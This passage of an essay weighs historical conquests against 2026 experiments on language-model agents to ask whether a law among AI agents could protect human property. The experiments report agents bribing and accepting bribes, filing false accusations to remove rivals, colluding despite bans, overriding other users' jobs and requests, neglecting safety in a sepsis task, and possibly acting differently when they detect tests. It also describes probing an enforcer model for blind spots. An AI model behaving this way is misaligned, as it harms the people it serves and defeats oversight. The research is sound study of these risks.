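Both sides of the AI debate appeal to the history of conquest. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to past disregard for other cultures' property, while Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that conquerors usually took less than people imagine. Assadi adds that they took the most where the gap in sophistication was largest and they shared no legal system with the conquered.

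Assadi describes the removal of the Cherokee from the American South-East as a damaging mistake. Thomas Jefferson had encouraged Native Americans to adopt modern farming, which needed less land, so that they could give up the rest without harm. Andrew Jackson abandoned that policy, partly from racist ideology and partly because the government couldn't keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then found American promises harder to believe, which made later wars worse.

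Some well-documented facts fit this account poorly. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Native American title to land there. A year later Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans fall into debt, because they would then sell land. Removal therefore pursued an older aim by harsher means. Many Georgians also profited from it. Prospectors found gold on Cherokee land around 1829, and in 1832 the state gave the land to white citizens by lottery.

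The Cherokee had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers drove the Cherokee west, and thousands died. Both sides used the same legal system, but it didn't protect the Cherokee because nobody with the power to enforce the ruling would do so. The Cherokee were still a separate nation on separate land, which made them easy to single out, so the case also supports Grace's warning against giving humans and AIs separate laws.

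Assadi is right that the seizure of Cherokee property damaged trust, since other tribes learned to fear the United States. But the argument from precedent requires those who seize property to fear one another, and there is little sign that white Georgians felt less secure in their own property after dividing up the Cherokee's.

Assadi notes that the British did not confiscate everything in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But this restraint was uneven. In the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without an heir it recognised. After the rebellion of 1857, Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights and treaties. The British were few, and they relied on Indian soldiers, taxpayers and princes to govern the country. Their restraint is therefore better evidence that being useful or dangerous protects people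 than that the British respected property as such.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. In Assadi's account, rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off from Australia about 12,000 years before the conquest, they had lost much of their technology, and they had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. The last point is wrong, or at least much too strong. From 1830 the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to talk to the surviving groups, and he persuaded most of them to leave the main island by making promises that the colony did not keep. Many soon died in exile. Aboriginal Tasmanians live on the island today, although Assadi's account suggests that their community died out completely.

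Whether the strong needed the people they ruled explains these cases at least as well as Assadi's account does. In India the British wanted taxes and service from the people they ruled. In Georgia and Tasmania settlers mainly wanted the land, and the people living on it were in the way. Convicts supplied much of the labour in Tasmania, so colonists had little use for its inhabitants. The gap in sophistication was much smaller in Georgia than in Tasmania, yet in both places the inhabitants lost almost all their land. Three cases can't settle the matter, but they give little support to the idea that respect for property protects people whom the strong do not need.

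Assadi draws the narrower conclusion that humans would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs met human society suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI gradually joined mixed organisations. This is reasonable, but gradual change and shared institutions do not guarantee safety. The Cherokee had decades to adapt and still lost their land, and English villagers lost their common land to neighbours who had always shared their country and its law.

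### Where history is a poor guide to AI agents

Historians can study Genoa's clans because the city kept annals and thousands of contracts. Many orders that collapsed early left no such records, so we can't use the surviving cases to estimate how often powerful agents manage to limit one another. Scholars also tend to choose cases already knowing how they ended. A single case can still show that a weak arbiter can keep the peace between stronger parties, or that law can be stable while leaving most people out.

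The powerful in all these cases were human. They could feel sympathy for their victims, and a moral campaign helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery in its colonies. Developers might give AI agents similar sympathies, but they could fail to. Human rulers also age and can't copy themselves. King John's death helped end the civil war that his broken promises had started, but there would be no such relief from an AI agent that could run indefinitely.

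Every past elite also depended on other people's labour, and even slave-owners had to keep their workers alive. Landed aristocrats are the closest precedent for Hanson's retirees, since many lived on rents and kept their estates for centuries after losing their military role. But they had seats in Parliament and relatives in high office, and the people around them were no more capable than they were.

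## How current AI agents behave as rule-followers and enforcers

The historical limits on kings and clans lasted only while some people noticed breaches and were willing to lose something to punish them. A law among AI agents would need enforcers who did the same, refused a share of the gains from breaches, and obeyed the rules themselves even when they were unlikely to be punished. Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in such situations, mostly in simulations from 2026.

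### Noticing a breach and acting on it

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of nine agents running the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else were discharged at $500, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

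In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for two weaker models. When the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse at keeping their standards in a team.

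To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often, noticed less often that it was missing sick patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Some agents treated the problem as somebody else's job. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job but much less of the gap on the news job.

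The agents in these teams shared a goal and had nothing to gain from the harm, yet they often let it happen. This is a bad sign for any law that relies on one of several enforcers to act. On the sepsis job, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not help, and neither did having them review one another's work. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work. AI agents with no common superior could likewise agree in advance on who responds to which breach, though this would also make the named enforcer the obvious one to bribe.

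The same passivity appears when agents serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a computing budget too small for all the jobs. As the groups grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Groups of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another completed 30% of the most valuable work possible, compared with 64% when one agent served everybody. Adding an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own helped at every group size.

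### Paying to punish

In the boycott model, enforcers give up their own resources to punish a breach. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would do this. Seven agents played for 15 rounds. In each round, they received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Agents who had joined a group with sanctions then received another 20 tokens. They could keep these, spend one to take three from another member, or spend one to give another member one.

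People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. All nine model versions rewarded more often than they punished, with punishment-to-reward ratios from 0 to 0.88. Rewards were enough to keep contributions high for some models. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did, but OpenAI's o1-mini contributed only 5.4. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But a preference for rewards would be a problem for the rule of law in newer models too, because an agent that can gain 100 by robbing someone will not stop when its neighbours offer it 10 for good behaviour.

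Willingness to punish also does not help if the punishment falls on the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option of costly punishment did not raise cooperation at any model size tested. Agents that contributed more tended to receive more punishment, so the punishment gave agents no reason to contribute.

### Taking a bribe

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) examined bribery in 4,320 games, each with 15 rounds and five players all running the same model. Each round, every player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool. One player, the leader, could fine the others. In some games, the other players could also offer the leader a payment. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the player who made it, so any leniency was the leader's choice.

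GPT-5.6 Luna leaders were very lenient towards members who offered to pay. The table gives the average fine for members who contributed nothing, in games where the others could not see the payments.

| What the leader's instructions asked for | Fine without an offer | Fine with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Its own earnings and the group's | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| The group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

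Paying the leader can make it profitable to contribute nothing. Suppose every point in the pool returns half a point to each of the five players, one of the three rates in the study. A member who keeps all 10 points ends up 5 points better off than one who contributes them. A fine of 7.7 makes that unprofitable, but if the member pays the leader 1 point and the fine drops to 1.8, keeping the points yields a gain of 2.2. Members evidently noticed, since after an offer had gone unpunished, they made another offer and again contributed nothing in 75% to 83% of cases.

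The option of paying the leader did more harm when payments were public. It lowered the earnings of GPT-5.6 Luna groups by 5.5% to 8.4% when payments were private, and by 8.4% to 20.2% when everyone could see past contributions, offers and fines. Members may have learned from the public record that bribes worked. Common knowledge of a breach helps only those who can respond to it, and these members could do nothing about a corrupt leader, whereas the citizens in Weingast's game could resist one.

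In groups of Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, members hardly ever offered payments, and leaders generally did not reward the few who did. But leaders instructed to maximise only their own earnings fined everyone more heavily once payments were possible, and their groups' earnings fell by 11.5% when payments were private. Models evidently differ in whether they resist bribes, and resisting them doesn't guarantee good judgement about how much to punish.

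### Accusing the innocent

Enforcers can also abuse the law to get rid of competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built three simulated worlds in which agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. Each world had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report one another for breaking them. At first, any report removed the accused agent from the game, so it earned nothing more.

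Half of the agents in each world were bad actors. In the most interesting version, these agents had been trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three worlds, but they still broke the rules more often than the others. They also filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot worlds, where losing any competitor was good for business. The system then removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. Only the badly trained agents wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors. In rare cases, they tried to get others to join in a false accusation, a small step towards the coalitions that push out rivals.

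In the lake experiment, the same kind of agents reported mostly real offenders, because overfishing left fewer fish for everyone. Self-interest led agents to enforce the rule honestly when violations hurt them, but to make false accusations when they only stood to gain from removing the accused. Miners in gold-rush California had the second reason to accuse foreigners. These experiments don't show whether agents will give anything up to enforce a rule, because reporting required no sacrifice.

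Ye and Steinhardt then tried better ways of handling reports. The simplest was to have a small model check each accusation before removing anyone. Another also removed the accuser if the accusation failed the check. Two other methods gave each agent a reputation based on its past reports, so that accusations from unreliable agents counted for less. In the first, an agent with v accurate reports and f false ones had a reputation of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f). This allows an agent to hide false reports among true ones. After ten of each, its reputation is still 0.52, compared with 0.67 at the start. In the second, each false report counts for more than the one before. If the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the same agent's reputation falls to 0.07.

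The table shows how well each method separated good agents from bad ones when the bad agents had been trained on unrelated bad data. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

| How the system handled reports | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed everyone accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checked, and removed false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
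| Used reputations | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Used reputations with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Reputations with growing penalties came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations of world and type of bad actor. Treating accusers harshly backfired in the chatbot world because honest agents also make mistakes. The overall result is encouraging for designing a law among AI agents, but somebody has to run the checks and keep the records. Agents without a common superior would first have to agree on who does this.

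### Obeying a rule that nobody enforces

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of a written rule without punishment. Two AI agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products, and each round they decided how much of each to make. They could earn more by dividing the market, with each firm dominating one product. In some runs, no rule prohibited this. In others, the agents' instructions banned collusion, but nobody enforced the ban. In the rest, a program monitored the market and punished suspicious patterns under published rules. Penalties started with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and could end in suspension.

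The researchers ran each arrangement 90 times and graded the market from 0, for no sign of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion.

| | No rule | Written ban only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average grade for two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement kept firms from colluding as much as they otherwise would have, but they still broke the rules. The enforcement program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

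These agents behaved much as game theory predicts for selfish players. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, punishment deters collusion if pS is at least as large as the extra profit per round, where p is the chance of punishment and S is the loss it causes. If collusion brings in an extra 100 and the program catches it half the time, the loss must be at least 200. The program loses nothing by punishing and can't be bribed, so the experiment doesn't test the hardest part of enforcement among equals, which is getting them to punish when they have reasons not to. The experiment also used small models told to maximise profit, and it judged collusion by market outcomes rather than intent. Larger models might be more likely to obey a written ban.

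Current models differ widely in how much they respect other people's interests. In the computing-budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues counted how often an agent stopped or shrank another user's job without agreement. GPT and Qwen agents averaged between 3.9 and 7.1 times per session, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59, and Claude Opus 5 never did it. This is expropriation on a very small scale. Sessions with such interference usually completed more valuable work, which gave agents a respectable reason to interfere. An AI agent could similarly justify taking resources from humans by saying it would use them better.

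In another setting, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Agents for other users overrode the request at least once in 65% to 77% of sessions, depending on the model. Written house rules against this helped Claude agents somewhat, but the overrides continued. Having the software block the final order until the agent had read its messages worked better. In reruns of failed sessions, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time with this block and 46% without it. Many of the failures were thus due to haste rather than disregard for others, and a technical barrier can prevent such failures without changing what an agent cares about.

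### What the agents had at stake

None of these agents could keep anything after the experiment. The punishment, bribery and reporting games lasted 15 rounds, and the worst that could happen to a player was to stop earning points. The theory, by contrast, relies on agents that expect to live with the results for a very long time. An agent that takes a bribe in one of these games might not take one if it could lose everything when the law collapsed.

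*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no existing experiment amounts to a real society of AI agents. Such a society would require agents with their own objectives, shared rules, the freedom to decide for themselves, and a large population that interacts over a long time. The programming teams lack separate objectives, since all nine agents worked toward the same goal, and the two-firm markets lack a large population.

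The agents may also detect that they are being tested. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. It is hard to guess how this would skew the results. A model might refuse a bribe because it treats the game as a test of honesty, or accept one because it treats the points as worthless. Finally, most of these models were trained on similar text, including much writing about human games and markets. Their behaviour may partly repeat what people have written about such situations, and agents with very different training might behave in ways these experiments would not reveal.

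### Fear of punishment and acceptance of the law

The selfish firms obeyed when punishment made it worthwhile. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law from the viewpoint of a "bad man", who wants to know only what the courts will do to him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1961 that this leaves out people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct. They stop at a red light on an empty road, and they criticise others who don't. For them, an act's illegality is a reason not to do it, even if nobody will find out.

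Agents that obey the law out of self-interest and agents that accept it as a reason in itself behave alike while punishment is likely. Only the second kind would still obey when they can hide a breach, when the game is about to end, or when they have grown too strong for the others to punish, so a law that rests on self-interest fails in these situations.

Developers might therefore train AI agents to follow the law. Kolt describes a field called legal alignment, in which researchers propose designing AI systems to operate in accordance with "legal rules, principles, and methods". Such systems would comply with existing laws and also respect the values that keep legal institutions legitimate. Respect for those values matters to humans because an agent that only obeyed the law would help expropriate them if the law were changed through the proper procedure to require it, and Kolt expects AI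 agents to take part in writing the law. But legal values are much vaguer than legal rules, so agents trained to respect them might disagree about what those values require.

An agent that obeys the law also won't necessarily enforce it. Most people who would never steal feel no duty to pursue thieves at their own expense. An AI agent trained only to obey would leave human property alone but might stand by while another agent seized it. For agents to support the law as the theory requires, developers would also have to train them to join in punishing breaches, including those against parties who can do nothing for the agents in return.

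It is uncertain how well such training would hold. Ye and Steinhardt found that agents trained on more bad advice and insecure code filed more false reports, although nobody had trained them to abuse a reporting system. A little careless training on an unrelated subject might similarly weaken an agent's respect for the law. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, points out that training binds only one model, whereas rules enforced from outside bind every agent, whatever its inclinations. Because "no polity has ever relied on good character alone", Ghoroghi would use both training and outside enforcement.

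### How a few unconditional enforcers change the rest

Not every agent would need such training. The boycott formula implies that it takes five buyers to deter a seller who would save 8 by cheating, if the price is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose there are ten buyers, and each selfish buyer thinks any other selfish buyer has a 30% chance of joining a boycott. A selfish buyer who joins needs at least four of the other nine to join too. Some of the ten may be unconditional enforcers, who always join.

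| Unconditional enforcers among the ten buyers | Chance that enough others join |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 100% |

If a selfish buyer loses 2 by joining, would gain 5 from a successful boycott, and expects the law to collapse if it stays out, it joins when the chance of success is above 40%. A single unconditional enforcer is then enough to bring in all nine selfish buyers, if they know about that enforcer. The 30% estimate also rises once each buyer realises that the others are making the same calculation.

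Weaker parties could gain even more. In the earlier peasant example, any large buyer could have deterred the cheating alone but had no selfish reason to. One unconditional enforcer whose rule covered everyone would be enough to protect the peasant. Humans who owned a great deal would need more enforcers, because it takes more boycotters to deter the seizure of more valuable property. If seizing human property were worth 8 to an agent, protecting it would again take five enforcers.

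With five or more unconditional enforcers, the selfish buyers can leave all the enforcement to them. That does no harm while the threat of punishment is enough to keep sellers honest, but if breaches are frequent, the enforcers bear all the losses from enforcing and may fall behind agents that never punish anyone. An agent planning a breach would also try to disable known enforcers first, much as rulers in the laboratory targeted those who had resisted.

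### Enforcers that fail together

If one developer trained its models to enforce the law unconditionally and the others did not, all the unconditional enforcers might be copies of one model. Copies tend to make the same choice when they receive the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents did better if they did not all make the same choice. Each agent's instructions included a number, which was either the same for all nine or different for each. With OpenAI's Sol model, groups completed 5.1 of 8 jobs on average when the numbers were the same and 7.3 when they differed. The agents chose each option about equally often overall in both cases, but members of a group with the same number more often made the same choice and failed together.

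For enforcers, the danger is that all the copies overlook the same breach. Suppose ten unconditional enforcers each have a 10% chance of overlooking a breach, and enforcing the law takes at least five of them. If their mistakes are independent, fewer than five will act in about one case in 6,800. If all ten are copies that make the same mistakes, none will act in one case in ten.

The real danger is probably greater, because breaches are not random. An agent with access to the same model could privately test thousands of plans on it and carry out one that the model classified as lawful. The developer would also be a weak point, because it could disable every unconditional enforcer at once by retraining the model, and a thief who took control of the model could do the same. The selfish agents would then have to guess whether anyone else would still enforce the rules, and those that had joined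 only because of the unconditional enforcers might no longer take part.

Having several developers' models enforce the rules should help, but models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In the market experiment, pairs of firms that ran different companies' models colluded about as much as pairs that ran the same one. When there was no rule, their average collusion grades were 3.2 and 3.0, respectively. Developers could test how independent their enforcers are by giving them all the same difficult cases and counting how often they are wrong together. They would have to keep some of those cases secret, because an agent planning a breach could exploit a published list of shared blind spots.
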